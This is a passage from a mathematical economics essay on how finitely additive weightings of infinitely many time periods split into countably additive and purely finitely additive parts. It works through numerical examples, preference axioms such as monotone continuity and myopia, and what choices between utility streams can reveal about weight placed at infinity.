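No countably additive weighting approximates $\mu$ well on every set of periods. If $\gamma$ is countably additive, $\gamma(\{n, n+1, \dots\})$ goes to zero while $\mu(\{n, n+1, \dots\})$ stays at or above $\lambda$, so for any $\varepsilon > 0$ the two differ by more than $\lambda - \varepsilon$ on some tail. Choosing a discount factor closer to one makes this gap appear on a later tail but doesn't reduce it.

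The masses of finitely many periods give only an upper bound on $\lambda$. If the first fifty add up to 0.6, $\lambda$ could be anything from 0 to 0.4, because later periods may carry any part of the remaining 0.4.

### A mixed weighting worked through

Let $\pi$ be a weighting that gives every period zero, and define

$$\mu(A) = 0.6 \sum_{t \in A} 0.1 \times 0.9^t \;+\; 0.4\,\pi(A).$$

One can construct such a weighting by putting 0.6 on discounting with $\delta = 0.9$ and 0.4 on period $n$, then letting $n$ grow. For each $n$ the weighting is countably additive. The limit along a free ultrafilter still includes the 0.4, but none of it falls on any single period. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) obtain purely finitely additive measures with values 0 and 1 as limits of point masses in this way in *All Games Have Equilibria*, a study of finitely additive strategies in infinite games.

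We now apply the recipe to $\mu$. The masses of the periods are 0.06, 0.054, 0.0486 and so on, a geometric series with sum $0.06/(1-0.9) = 0.6$, so $\lambda = 0.4$. The tail from period $n$ has weight $0.6 \times 0.9^n + 0.4$, which is about 0.609 at $n = 10$, 0.403 at $n = 50$ and 0.40002 at $n = 100$.

Consider a stream that gives 10 in each of the first ten periods and 2 in every later period. Its discounted value is $10(1 - 0.9^{10}) + 2 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 7.21$, so discounting ranks it above a constant stream of 6. Under $\mu$, the dated part contributes $0.6 \times 7.21 \approx 4.33$ and the part at infinity contributes $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$. The total is about 5.13, so the constant stream of 6 now ranks higher. Since the stream converges, this result does not depend on the choice of $\pi$.

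The value of the alternating stream $(1,0,1,0,\dots)$ depends on the choice of $\pi$. Let $E$ be the set of even periods. Its countably additive weight is $0.06/(1-0.81) \approx 0.316$, and the purely finitely additive part adds $0.4\,\pi(E)$, so the stream's value can be anything from about 0.316 to 0.716. With a shift-invariant $\pi$, it is about 0.516. If we know that $\mu(E) \approx 0.436$, subtracting the countably additive weight leaves 0.12 for the purely finitely additive part, so $\pi(E) = 0.12/0.4 = 0.3$.

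No evidence about a finite stretch of time would reveal this $\lambda$. Suppose a second weighting has the same masses as $\mu$ for the first million periods and puts all the remaining weight, just over 0.4, on the next one. It agrees with $\mu$ on every set of periods drawn from the first million, but it is countably additive, so its $\lambda$ is zero.

### The construction on a general σ-algebra

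On an uncountable space, adding up the masses of single points may miss a large countably additive part. Lebesgue measure, the ordinary measure of length, is countably additive on the interval from 0 to 1 but gives each point zero mass, so adding up points would give zero for its countably additive part.

The remedy is to add up larger pieces. Traynor (1972), in *A General Hewitt-Yosida Decomposition*, obtains the countably additive part as a limit of sums over ever finer countable partitions. For a non-negative measure the limit is an infimum:

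$$\mu_c(A) = \inf \Big\{ \sum_{i} \mu(A_i) \;:\; A_1, A_2, \dots \text{ is a countable partition of } A \Big\}.$$

Cutting a piece into countably many smaller ones never raises the sum, because the weights of disjoint sets add up to at most the weight of their union. For a countably additive measure the sum stays the same, so the formula returns Lebesgue measure unchanged. On $\mathbb{N}$ the finest partition of a set is into single periods. This partition is countable, so it attains the infimum, and the formula reduces to the recipe for periods.

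To show that $\mu_c$ is countably additive, let $A$ be the union of disjoint sets $A_1, A_2, \dots$. Cutting a partition of $A$ along these sets does not increase its sum, and the pieces inside each $A_n$ form a partition of $A_n$. Hence $\mu_c(A) \ge \sum_n \mu_c(A_n)$. For the reverse inequality, let $\varepsilon > 0$ and choose for each $n$ a partition of $A_n$ whose sum is within $\varepsilon/2^n$ of $\mu_c(A_n)$. Together these form a countable partition of $A$, so $\mu_c(A) \le \sum_n \mu_c(A_n) + \varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ is arbitrary, $\mu_c(A) = \sum_n \mu_c(A_n)$.

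The measure $\mu_c$ is also the largest countably additive measure below $\mu$. If $\gamma$ is countably additive and $\gamma \le \mu$, then $\gamma(A) = \sum_i \gamma(A_i) \le \sum_i \mu(A_i)$ for every countable partition $\{A_i\}$ of $A$. Taking the infimum over these partitions gives $\gamma(A) \le \mu_c(A)$.

The rest of the theorem for non-negative measures follows from this. Let $\mu_p = \mu - \mu_c$, and suppose $\gamma$ is a countably additive measure with $0 \le \gamma \le \mu_p$. Then $\gamma + \mu_c$ is countably additive and lies below $\mu$, so it cannot exceed $\mu_c$, and $\gamma$ is zero. So $\mu_p$ is purely finitely additive. Now suppose $\mu = \gamma + \pi$ is another split into non-negative parts, with $\gamma$ countably additive and $\pi$ purely finitely additive. Then $\gamma \le \mu_c$. The difference $\mu_c - \gamma$ is countably additive and no larger than $\mu -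 \gamma = \pi$, so it is zero and the two splits coincide.

*A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (2026) instead starts from the decomposition and deduces that $\mu_c$ is the largest countably additive measure below $\mu$. If $\nu \le \mu$ is countably additive, the positive part of $\nu - \mu_c$ is a countably additive measure below $\mu_p$, so it is zero.

Traynor's version covers not only real-valued measures but also measures with values in any commutative group that has a suitable notion of closeness, provided that the values tend to zero along every sequence of disjoint sets. Such a group need not have an order, so an infimum may not be defined, but the limit over partitions still is. When a weighting gives each set of periods a finite list of numbers, such as one for each of three criteria, one can split each number separately. Traynor's theorem also handles values in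 infinite-dimensional spaces.

### How far apart the two parts are

Two countably additive measures are *singular* if some set carries all of one and none of the other. The countably additive and purely finitely additive parts of a measure satisfy only a weaker condition. In Toland's restatement of another result of Yosida and Hewitt, if $\gamma$ is countably additive and $\mu$ is purely finitely additive, there are sets $E_1 \supset E_2 \supset \dots$ such that every $E_k$ carries the whole mass of $\mu$, and $\gamma(E_k)$ tends to zero. On $\mathbb{N}$, the tails $\{k, k+1, \dots\}$ have this property.

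A single set of periods need not separate the two measures completely. Discounting gives every period positive weight, so it gives zero weight only to the empty set, which also has zero weight under $\mu$. Starting the tail later can make its discounted weight arbitrarily small, but that weight stays positive.

Transforming a measure can also mix its parts. Zhdanok and Khuruma (2021), in *Decompositions of finitely additive Markov chains and invariant measures in discrete space*, describe a random process on the interval from 0 to 1. At each step it moves to 0 with probability one half, and otherwise to a point drawn from a purely finitely additive measure $\eta$. The distribution $\tfrac12\delta_0 + \tfrac12\eta$, where $\delta_0$ is a unit mass at 0, stays the same from step to step, but one step turns its countably additive part, $\tfrac12\delta_0$, into $\tfrac14\delta_0 + \tfrac14\eta$.

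By a theorem of Šidák that Zhdanok and Khuruma cite, if the transition probabilities are countably additive, then the countably additive and purely finitely additive parts of an invariant measure are both invariant. Moving every period one step forward is a transition of this kind, so if a weighting is invariant under it, both of its parts are too.

### Points added at infinity

Adding points to $\mathbb{N}$ gives the weight at infinity a location. Khan and colleagues describe each element of a set by a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for every subset $B$. The entry is 1 if the element belongs to $B$ and 0 otherwise. They then add every list for which any finite selection of entries matches the same entries in some element's list. For $\mathbb{N}$ the result is the *Stone-Čech compactification*, written $\beta\mathbb{N}$.

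For each added point, a set of periods is big if its closure in $\beta\mathbb{N}$ contains the point and small otherwise. The big sets form a free ultrafilter, and each free ultrafilter comes from exactly one added point. Every bounded stream extends to a continuous function on $\beta\mathbb{N}$, whose value at an added point is the stream's limit along the corresponding ultrafilter. For the alternating stream, this value is 1 at some added points and 0 at the others.

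Let $\hat{B}$ be the set of all points, old and new, whose entry for $B$ is 1, and give it the weight $\hat\mu(\hat{B}) = \mu(B)$. Countable additivity holds on these enlarged sets because $\mu$ is finitely additive and, as *On additive property of finitely additive measures* (2019) explains, no infinite union of disjoint, non-empty enlarged sets is itself an enlarged set. A standard theorem then extends $\hat\mu$ to a countably additive measure on $\beta\mathbb{N}$.

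This also explains the missing mass. The sets $\{0\}, \{1\}, \{2\}, \dots$ cover $\mathbb{N}$ but not $\hat{\mathbb{N}} = \beta\mathbb{N}$. The original periods carry mass $\sum_t \mu(\{t\}) = 1 - \lambda$, and the added points carry $\lambda$. In the mixed example, these are 0.6 and 0.4. A measure built from a free ultrafilter puts all its mass on a single added point. More generally, *On the Rudin-Blass Ordering of Measures* (2025) notes that every finitely additive probability that vanishes on finite sets of periods corresponds to a countably additive one on the added points, and vice versa.

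The mass on the added points identifies the purely finitely additive part when the construction uses all subsets of $\mathbb{N}$, but not in general. If the same construction uses the Borel sets of the unit interval (those obtained from intervals by countable set operations), the added points receive all the mass of Lebesgue measure, which is countably additive. In *A General Measure Decomposition Theorem by Means of the Generalized Wallman Remainder*, Bachman and Stratigos use the added points of a more general compactification to extend and refine the decomposition theorem.

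### Errors to avoid in continuous time

In many economic models, time runs continuously from 0. Discounting at rate $\rho$ then gives a set of dates $A$ the weight $\int_A \rho e^{-\rho t}\,dt$. Every instant has weight zero, yet the weighting is countably additive and nearly all of its weight falls before some finite date. So in continuous time, a weighting that gives every instant weight zero need not be purely finitely additive.

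The tail formula also fails. In their example, Zhdanok and Khuruma let $\eta$ give weight one to the interval $(0, \varepsilon)$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$. Used as a weighting of dates, $\eta$ puts all its weight immediately after the present but on no particular date. It is purely finitely additive, although every tail that starts after date 0 has weight zero. The phrase "weight at infinity" suits $\mathbb{N}$, where all the mass of a purely finitely additive measure lies beyond any given date.

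One might hope to tell the two kinds of measure apart by testing them on continuous functions. Hensgen (1994), in *An example concerning the Yosida-Hewitt decomposition of finitely additive measures*, showed that this can fail completely. Hensgen gives a purely finitely additive $\varphi$ on the open interval from 0 to 1 that vanishes on every set of length zero and satisfies

$$\int f \, d\varphi = \int_0^1 f(u)\,du$$

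for every bounded continuous $f$. The difference between Lebesgue measure and $\varphi$ thus integrates every such function to zero. Yosida and Hewitt had asserted that a measure with this property must be purely finitely additive, but the countably additive part of this one is Lebesgue measure. Toland credits Michel Valadier with an earlier example, from 1987, for continuous functions on the closed interval.

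We can build a measure with these properties from very short intervals. For each $n$, we divide $(0,1)$ into $n$ equal cells and choose an interval of length $2^{-n}/n$ inside each. Let $\varphi_n(A)$ be the share of the chosen intervals' total length that lies in $A$, and let $\varphi(A)$ be the limit of $\varphi_n(A)$ along a free ultrafilter. The integral of a continuous $f$ against $\varphi_n$ is the average of $n$ values of $f$, one from each cell, so it tends to $\int_0^1 f(u)\,du$.

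To see that $\varphi$ is purely finitely additive, let $F_N$ be the union of all the intervals chosen from stage $N$ onwards. Then $\varphi(F_N) = 1$, but $F_N$ has length at most $2^{1-N}$. If $\gamma \le \varphi$ is countably additive, its whole mass lies on every $F_N$, and therefore on their intersection. The intersection has length zero, so it has no weight under $\varphi$ or $\gamma$, and hence $\gamma = 0$.

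*Finitely additive measures and complementability of Lipschitz-free spaces* (2017) uses the Hahn-Banach theorem to build purely finitely additive measures that agree with a given measure on continuous functions. One of these measures is concentrated on a set of Lebesgue measure zero, which is impossible for Hensgen's example.

The substitution $u = 1 - e^{-\rho t}$ maps the interval $(0,1)$ to the dates after the present and turns Lebesgue measure into discounting at rate $\rho$. Hensgen's $\varphi$ then becomes a purely finitely additive weighting that gives every bounded continuous path of utility the same value as discounting does, so the values of these paths are not enough to tell the two weightings apart. On $\mathbb{N}$, by contrast, the values of convergent streams determine both $\mu_c$ and $\lambda$.

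### The family of sets matters

The split also depends on which sets are measurable. Zhdanok and Khuruma prove that zero mass on every point does characterise purely finitely additive measures when all subsets of $X$ are measurable, even for many uncountable $X$. They assume the continuum hypothesis, and for larger sets they exclude cardinalities for which a theorem of Stanisław Ulam fails. Ulam's theorem says that a finite countably additive measure defined on all subsets is zero if it gives every point zero mass.

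Lebesgue measure has infinitely many finitely additive extensions to all subsets of the interval. Each extension assigns measure zero to every point, so under the same assumption each is purely finitely additive, even though Lebesgue measure is countably additive on the Borel sets.

Conversely, a purely finitely additive weighting on $\mathbb{N}$ can become countably additive when restricted to a smaller family of sets. One such family consists of the empty set, the even periods, the odd periods and $\mathbb{N}$. It contains no infinite sequence of disjoint non-empty sets, so the restricted weighting is countably additive. Countable additivity therefore rules out weight at infinity only if the family of sets is rich enough. A σ-algebra that contains each one-period set is sufficient, because it also contains the tails, and countable additivity forces their weights to shrink to zero.

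Yosida and Hewitt's paper also contained a conjecture on finitely additive set functions. Ramachandran (1972) gave a counterexample to it in *A note on finitely additive set functions*. Neither that result nor Hensgen's affects the decomposition theorem.

### Measures with infinite total

The theorem assumes a bounded measure. Undiscounted total utility corresponds to counting measure, which assigns each set of periods its number of members, so $\mathbb{N}$ has infinite measure. The split is not unique for this measure.

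Let $\pi(A)$ be 0 if $A$ is finite and $\infty$ if $A$ is infinite. This is finitely additive and gives every period zero, so it is purely finitely additive. Adding it to counting measure changes nothing, because finite sets gain zero and infinite sets already have infinite measure. Counting measure therefore decomposes both as itself plus 0 and as itself plus $\pi$. The method for weightings finds the remainder by subtraction, which is undefined here on infinite sets because it gives $\infty - \infty$.

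Beketov (2026), in *Generalized Limits of Finitely Additive Measures on Locally Compact Groups*, gives the corresponding example for Lebesgue measure on the whole line and shows how much of the theorem still holds. If the space can be divided into countably many sets of finite measure, as $\mathbb{N}$ can be divided into single periods, then the countably additive part is still unique. The possible purely finitely additive parts include a smallest one, and choosing it makes the decomposition unique again. For counting measure, this smallest part is zero.

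Beketov's proof first splits the measure on the sets where it is finite, since subtraction works there, and then extends the countably additive part to the remaining sets. On any set $E$, the purely finitely additive part is the supremum of its values on the subsets of $E$ where the countably additive part is finite.

An infinite measure can change type when scaled down to a total mass of one. Beketov does this scaling by dividing the measure of $A \cap E_n$ by the measure of $E_n$, for a growing sequence of sets $E_n$, and taking a generalised limit. For counting measure on $\mathbb{N}$, with $E_n$ as the first $n$ periods, the result is a weighting by long-run frequencies, so each period gets zero weight. This weighting is purely finitely additive, although counting measure has no purely finitely additive part in Beketov's decomposition.

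## Deriving a weighting from preferences and testing for weight at infinity

The decomposition applies to a weighting, but someone choosing between policies usually starts from judgements that one stream is better than another. If these judgements satisfy four axioms, exactly one weighting reproduces them. That weighting has no weight at infinity if and only if the judgements also satisfy a fifth axiom, monotone continuity.

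### Four axioms on preferences

Write $x \succsim y$ if stream $x$ is at least as good as stream $y$, $x \succ y$ if it is better, and $x \sim y$ if the two are equally good. A number such as 5 also stands for the constant stream $(5,5,5,\dots)$. Dong-Xuan and Bich state the axioms as follows:

- *Weak order.* For any two streams, $x \succsim y$ or $y \succsim x$. If $x \succsim y$ and $y \succsim z$, then $x \succsim z$.
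- *Monotonicity.* If $x_t \ge y_t$ in every period, then $x \succsim y$. Also, $1 \succ 0$.
- *Continuity.* If $x \succsim y \succsim z$, the numbers $\alpha$ in $[0,1]$ with $\alpha x + (1-\alpha)z \succsim y$ form a closed set, and so do those with $y \succsim \alpha x + (1-\alpha)z$.
- *Invariance to a common stream.* If $x \sim y$, then $x + z \sim y + z$ for every stream $z$.

Invariance is the most demanding of these. Since $z$ may add a different amount in each period, whether two streams are equally good can depend only on their period-by-period differences. Dong-Xuan and Bich take the axiom from Chambers and Echenique, who interpret it as allowing each generation its own zero point on the utility scale.

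The earlier nonlinear rule, which values a stream by its worst period, also violates invariance. Anyone who cares about inequality between generations therefore has a reason to reject the axiom. A weaker version, which applies only when $z$ is constant, leads to valuations that use several weightings at once.

### Building the weighting

We first find, for each stream $x$, a constant stream that is equally good. Let $a$ and $b$ be the infimum and supremum of $x$. By monotonicity, $b \succsim x \succsim a$. By continuity, the constants in $[a,b]$ that are at least as good as $x$ form a closed set, and so do those that are at most as good. Every constant in the interval belongs to at least one of these sets. An interval is never the union of two disjoint, non-empty closed sets, so some constant $c$ belongs to both, and $x \sim c$.

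Without continuity there may be no such constant. Suppose a planner compares streams by a generalised limit and uses period 0 only to break ties. This ranking satisfies the other three axioms, but it places $(1,0,0,\dots)$ above the constant 0 and below every positive constant.

The constant is also unique. If $c > d$ and $c \sim d$, subtracting $d$ from both gives $e \sim 0$, where $e = c - d > 0$. Adding $e$ repeatedly gives $0 \sim e \sim 2e \sim 3e$ and so on. But some multiple of $e$ exceeds 1, so it is better than 0 by monotonicity, which is a contradiction. So higher constants are strictly better. Let $I(x)$ be the constant equivalent to $x$. Then $x \succsim y$ exactly when $I(x) \ge I(y)$.

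Linearity follows from two uses of invariance. Adding $y$ to both sides of $x \sim I(x)$ gives $x + y \sim I(x) + y$. Adding the constant $I(x)$ to both sides of $y \sim I(y)$ gives $I(x) + y \sim I(x) + I(y)$. Therefore

$$I(x+y) = I(x) + I(y).$$

Therefore $I(qx) = q\,I(x)$ for every rational $q$. Any real number $a$ is a limit of rationals $q$. Monotonicity implies that $|I(z)| \le \|z\|$ for every stream $z$, so $|I(ax) - q\,I(x)| = |I((a-q)x)| \le |a-q|\,\|x\|$. The last bound tends to zero as $q$ approaches $a$, so $I(ax) = a\,I(x)$.

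The functional $I$ is thus linear, non-negative on non-negative streams, and equal to 1 on $(1,1,1,\dots)$. By Hildebrandt's theorem, it is the integral with respect to the weighting $\mu(A) = I(1_A)$. No other weighting represents the same preference, because any that did would assign each constant stream its own level as its value, and would therefore assign each $x$ the value $I(x)$.

A planner's preferences now determine the weight of each set. For example, if the planner is indifferent between one unit in every even period and 0.45 units in every period, the even periods have weight 0.45. Conversely, every weighting, including those that put zero on each period, gives a preference that satisfies the four axioms, so the axioms do not restrict $\lambda$.

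### Monotone continuity

Suppose $x \succ y$. Let $k$ be any utility level, and let $E_1 \supseteq E_2 \supseteq \dots$ be sets of periods with no period common to all of them. *Monotone continuity* requires that, for all large enough $n$, $x$ remains better than $y$ after we replace $x$'s utility with $k$ in every period of $E_n$. *The topology of fear* (Chichilnisky, 2009) quotes Arrow's version, which also allows the same replacement in $y$.

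Under the four axioms, this holds exactly when $\mu$ is countably additive. Suppose first that $\mu$ is countably additive. Then $\mu(E_n)$ tends to zero. Replacing utilities with $k$ on $E_n$ changes the value of a stream $x$ by at most $(\|x\| + |k|)\,\mu(E_n)$, which is eventually smaller than the gap between $I(x)$ and $I(y)$. The same argument applies to changes to $y$.

Suppose monotone continuity holds, and let $\varepsilon > 0$. The constant stream $\varepsilon$ is better than 0. Replacing its value with $\varepsilon - 1$ on $E_n$ gives a stream worth $\varepsilon - \mu(E_n)$. For large $n$ this new stream must still be better than 0, so $\mu(E_n) < \varepsilon$. Hence $\mu(E_n)$ tends to zero. For disjoint sets $A_1, A_2, \dots$ with union $A$, let $E_n$ be the union of the sets after $A_n$. Finite additivity gives $\mu(A) = \mu(A_1) + \dots + \mu(A_n) + \mu(E_n)$, and letting $n$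 grow gives countable additivity.

The tails $\{n, n+1, \dots\}$ are enough to test the axiom, since their weights tend to $\lambda$. Suppose $\lambda = 0.3$ and a constant stream of 0.15 drops to $-0.85$ from period $n$ onwards. The new stream is worth at most $0.15 - 0.3 = -0.15$, so it is worse than 0 however late the drop comes.

*On Qualitative Probability σ-Algebras* (Villegas 1964) introduced the axiom for comparisons of events by likelihood, without utilities. In this form, if every set in a decreasing sequence is at least as likely as $A$, so is their intersection. The same condition applies to judgements about which of two sets of periods matters more. Suppose $\mu$ puts weight 0.7 on discounting with $\delta = 0.9$ and 0.3 at infinity. Period 0 has weight 0.07 and every tail has weight above 0.3, so each tail matters more than period 0. The intersection of the tails is empty and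 has no weight, so the axiom fails.

Comparisons of sets alone don't always yield a weighting. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a ranking of the subsets of a five-element set that satisfies the usual axioms for likelihood but matches no measure. Villegas's existence theorem excludes atoms, which are sets of positive weight that cannot be split into smaller sets of positive weight, so it doesn't cover discounting, where every period is an atom. Mackenzie (2019), in *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms*, allows atoms if, for each one, less likely events can be sorted into three disjoint groups that are each at least as likely as the atom. Together with monotone continuity, this guarantees a unique countably additive measure. Discounting with $\delta = 0.9$ meets the condition. If the periods after $t$ are assigned to three groups in rotation, each group has more than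 2.6 times the weight of period $t$. One could therefore recover these discount weights by asking only which sets of periods matter more.

### Myopia and the Mackey topology

Economists have reached the same restriction by assuming impatience. *Myopic Economic Agents* (Brown and Lewis, 1978) studies preferences for which sufficiently delayed gains cannot reverse a strict preference. For a stream $z$, let $z^n$ be the stream that is 0 before period $n$ and agrees with $z$ from then on. A preference is *myopic* if $x \succ y$ implies $x \succ y + z^n$ for every $z$ and all large enough $n$. A weaker version requires this only for constant $z$, and the two are equivalent for monotone preferences.

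For preferences that satisfy the four axioms, myopia is equivalent to $\lambda = 0$. The added stream $z^n$ is worth at most $\|z\|\,\mu(\{n, n+1, \dots\})$, which tends to zero if $\lambda = 0$. If $\lambda > 0$, myopia fails because the constant stream $\lambda/2$ is better than 0, but one unit in every period from $n$ onwards is worth at least $\lambda$, however large $n$ is.

Chateauneuf and Ventura (2013), in *G-continuity, impatience and myopia for Choquet multi-period utilities*, distinguish myopia from a stronger property they call impatience. The two are equivalent for additive valuations but not, in general, for Choquet integrals, which allow the weight of a union of disjoint sets to differ from the sum of their weights.

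Brown and Lewis also connect myopia to continuity. Whether a preference is continuous depends on the topology, which specifies when streams are close. Under the sup norm, a change has the same size whenever it occurs, whereas in the *Mackey topology* a change becomes small if it is moved far enough into the future. *Future-blindness and the product topology* (Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo, 2026) describes this topology on bounded streams by measuring the size of $x$ as $\sup_t a_t |x_t|$, for each sequence of non-negative numbers $a_t$ that tends to zero. Streams converge to a limit if the size of their difference from it tends to zero for every such sequence. The stream with zero before period $n$ and one unit in every period from $n$ onwards has size $\sup_{t \ge n} a_t$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows, so these streams converge to zero.

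Raut's *Myopic Topologies on General Commodity Spaces* (1986) states Brown and Lewis's theorem that the Mackey topology is the finest locally convex Hausdorff topology for which every continuous preference is myopic. A locally convex topology comes from a family of size measures like these, and a Hausdorff topology separates any two different streams. A finer topology makes more preferences continuous, so the Mackey topology makes as many continuous as possible while ensuring that they are all myopic.

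For an additive valuation $I$, Mackey continuity is therefore another test for weight at infinity. If $I$ is continuous, it takes the delayed unit streams to zero, and since their values tend to $\lambda$, $\lambda = 0$. Conversely, if $\lambda = 0$, let $w_t$ be the weight of period $t$ and $r_t$ the total weight from $t$ onwards. Then

$$|I(x)| \le \sum_t w_t |x_t| \le \Big(\sum_t \frac{w_t}{\sqrt{r_t}}\Big) \sup_t \sqrt{r_t}\,|x_t| \le 2 \sup_t \sqrt{r_t}\,|x_t|,$$

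leaving out of the middle sum any periods with $r_t = 0$. The last step uses $w_t = r_t - r_{t+1}$, which gives $w_t/\sqrt{r_t} \le 2(\sqrt{r_t} - \sqrt{r_{t+1}})$. Since $\sqrt{r_t}$ tends to zero, it is one of the permitted sequences, and $I$ is continuous.

Other topologies impose other restrictions. Andrade and colleagues show that the product topology, in which convergence means convergence in each period separately, forces a planner to disregard all sufficiently distant periods, even if the gains there grow without limit. Linear valuations that are continuous in this topology use only finitely many periods, which rules out even discounting. At the other extreme, *Hyperopic topologies on l∞* studies preferences that value only the long run. Andrade and colleagues quote Lars-Gunnar Svensson's remark that in infinite-dimensional spaces a continuity assumption "reflects a value judgement".

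### Asking what a delayed permanent gain is worth

To look for weight at infinity, we can ask a planner which constant gain, starting now, is as good as one extra unit in every period from $n$ onwards. By invariance the answer does not depend on the stream to which we add the gains. It equals the weight of the tail from $n$. If $\mu$ mixes discounting with a weight $\lambda$ at infinity, the answer is

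$$\mu(\{n, n+1, \dots\}) = (1-\lambda)\,\delta^n + \lambda .$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the gain is worth 1 at $n = 0$, about 0.544 at $n = 10$ and about 0.304 at $n = 50$, and its value tends to 0.3 as $n$ grows. Under discounting alone, the values at $n = 10$ and $n = 50$ would be about 0.349 and 0.005. The weight of a single period is the drop in value when the gain starts one period later. A gain that starts in period 1 is worth 0.93, so period 0 has weight 0.07.

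The planner can answer yes-or-no questions instead of naming a number. For $n = 10$, we can ask whether the delayed gain is better than getting 0.5 in every period (yes), then 0.75 (no), then 0.625 (no). Ten such answers determine the gain's worth to within about 0.001.

If we assume the formula above, three answers are enough to compute $\lambda$. Let $a_0$, $a_{10}$ and $a_{20}$ be the answers for delays of 0, 10 and 20 periods, here 1, 0.544 and 0.385. Then

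$$\lambda = \frac{a_0 a_{20} - a_{10}^2}{a_0 + a_{20} - 2a_{10}} \approx 0.3 .$$

But this result depends as much on the assumed formula as on the answers. Suppose a second planner uses a countably additive weighting that gives 0.7 to discounting with $\delta = 0.9$ and 0.3 to discounting with $\delta = 0.999999$. At $n = 50$ the two planners' answers differ by only 0.000015. At $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ they are 0.3 and about 0.11, but a discount factor even closer to one would make them nearly equal there too.

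No finite list of questions avoids this problem if each stream in it takes finitely many values. Such a list divides $\mathbb{N}$ into finitely many sets on which every stream is constant. Hildebrandt's device of moving the whole weight of each set to its first period gives a countably additive weighting that values every stream on the list exactly as $\mu$ does. If the streams take infinitely many values, a fine enough division matches their values under $\mu$ to within any tolerance, so only exact answers can distinguish $\mu$ from a countably additive weighting. For example, a planner who is strictly indifferent between $(1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots)$ and 0 must give every period zero weight, but someone who merely finds the difference negligible may give the same answer.

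A measure of long-run frequency illustrates the difficulty. *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* (Stinchcombe, 1997) obtains such a measure as an accumulation point of the uniform distributions on $\{1, \dots, n\}$. For any finite list of sets and any tolerance, there are therefore uniform distributions with arbitrarily large $n$ that give each set a weight within that tolerance of the measure's. A planner who uses the measure and one who uses such a distribution can thus give practically identical answers about the listed sets, even though the first ignores every finite stretch of time and the second ignores everything after period $n$.

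We can learn more by asking about all delays at once. If a planner holds that a permanent gain of one unit is worth at least 0.29 however late it starts, then $\lambda \ge 0.29$. The planner's view is a general principle that no series of particular choices could establish.

### Technical convenience or ethical claim?

Mackenzie quotes Arrow's view that monotone continuity is a "harmless simplification almost inevitable in the formalization of any real-life problem". Dong-Xuan and Bich call it a technical assumption. The elicitation problem gives this view some support, because if a finite set of choices among finitely valued streams fits some weighting, it also fits one that satisfies monotone continuity.

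The axiom has large consequences for permanent changes, however. Suppose one extra unit today is better than nothing. Monotone continuity then implies that the extra unit is still better than nothing if utility falls to $-1000$ in every period from some sufficiently late date onwards. Discounting with $\delta = 0.9$ makes this trade acceptable from period 88, when the weighted loss falls below the gain's 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the weighted loss is at least 300 at every date, so the trade is never acceptable. Dong-Xuan and Bich drop the axiom when they want to allow equal treatment of all periods, which no countably additive weighting can provide.

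Chichilnisky makes a similar objection about risk, using an example of Arrow's. One cent is better than nothing, so monotone continuity requires that one cent with a small enough probability of death is also better than nothing. Arrow accepted this, though he admitted it may sound outrageous. Chichilnisky argues that there may be no probability of death low enough to accept for such a small gain, and offers a proof that monotone continuity is equivalent to insensitivity to rare events. The proof assumes that events shrinking to the empty set have measures that shrink to zero. This is true on a bounded interval but not on the whole real line, where the half-lines $(n, \infty)$ shrink to the empty set as $n$ grows but each has infinite length.

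The case for the axiom is stronger for risk than for time. A reason to accept a very small risk of death for some benefit is that the death will probably not happen. A permanent loss that starts in period $n$ affects everyone from $n$ onwards, and postponing it does not make it less likely. If there is a real chance that nobody will be alive by then, that chance should be included in the stream's utilities.

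Much of the literature on countable additivity concerns the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which derives a person's probabilities from preferences between uncertain acts. These probabilities need only be finitely additive. One mathematical reason for not requiring countable additivity is that no countably additive probability can extend length to all subsets of the real line. Liu (2019), in *Countable additivity, idealization, and conceptual realism*, replies that this depends on the axioms of set theory, and that one can restrict attention to measurable sets. The problem does not arise for streams, because any summable weights define a countably additive measure on all subsets of $\mathbb{N}$.

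The other reason, which mattered most to Bruno de Finetti, is that a countably additive probability cannot be uniform over the whole numbers. Liu cites a reply by Howson and Urbach that any actual process for picking a number would favour the early ones. That reply doesn't apply to generations, since nobody picks a generation at random and the demand for equal weights comes from ethics. Liu recommends presuming countable additivity and weakening it only when there is a need, and equal treatment of generations is plausibly such a need.

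On the other side, Mackenzie lists arguments that rational beliefs must be countably additive, including money pumps, in which a person accepts a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Stinchcombe and Liu both set out one that E. W. Adams published in 1962, and it has a close counterpart for generations. Take the weighting with $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.9$, under which period $t$ has weight $w_t = 0.07 \times 0.9^t$. For each $t$, let project $t$ give every period $w_t$ units and take 0.8 units from period $t$. The project is worth $w_t - 0.8\,w_t = 0.2\,w_t$, which is positive, so the planner approves it. The first $N$ projects together are worth $0.14\,(1 - 0.9^N)$, which rises towards 0.14. But the weights $w_t$ add up to 0.7, so if all the projects are carried out, each period gains 0.7 and loses 0.8, which leaves every generation 0.1 worse off.

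This could not happen with countably additive weights, because the gains would add up to 1 and exceed the cost. De Finetti answered such cases by saying that a rational person need not accept infinitely many bets. Liu considers this a double standard, because the theory already assumes unlimited powers of logical deduction. The answer is also less convincing for streams, where each generation could face one project. Still, a planner who evaluates the whole programme as a single stream assigns it a value of $-0.1$ and rejects it, so the loss arises only from approving the projects one at a time.

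Stinchcombe resolves the paradoxes by adding states that carry the missing probability, just as the points added to $\mathbb{N}$ carry the weight at infinity. Villegas had similarly argued that monotone continuity involves "no loss in generality", because one can extend a suitable likelihood ranking to one that satisfies it. This is a natural remedy for uncertainty, since the original list of states may have been incomplete.

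For streams, the added points bear none of the burden of any finite batch of projects, so in the limit they gain 0.7 from the programme while every actual period loses 0.1. The programme's value on the enlarged set is $0.3 \times 0.7 - 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.14$, which equals the limit of the values of the finite batches. The paradox disappears only because the calculation includes a gain at points where no generation lives.

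## Treating all periods equally: Banach limits and long-run averages

Equal treatment of periods makes the weight at infinity one, whereas monotone continuity makes it zero. The usual axiom of equal treatment, *finite anonymity*, requires a planner to be indifferent between a stream and any stream obtained by permuting finitely many of its periods. For example, the planner must be indifferent between $(5,1,2,2,\dots)$ and $(1,5,2,2,\dots)$.

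### Equal weights must be zero

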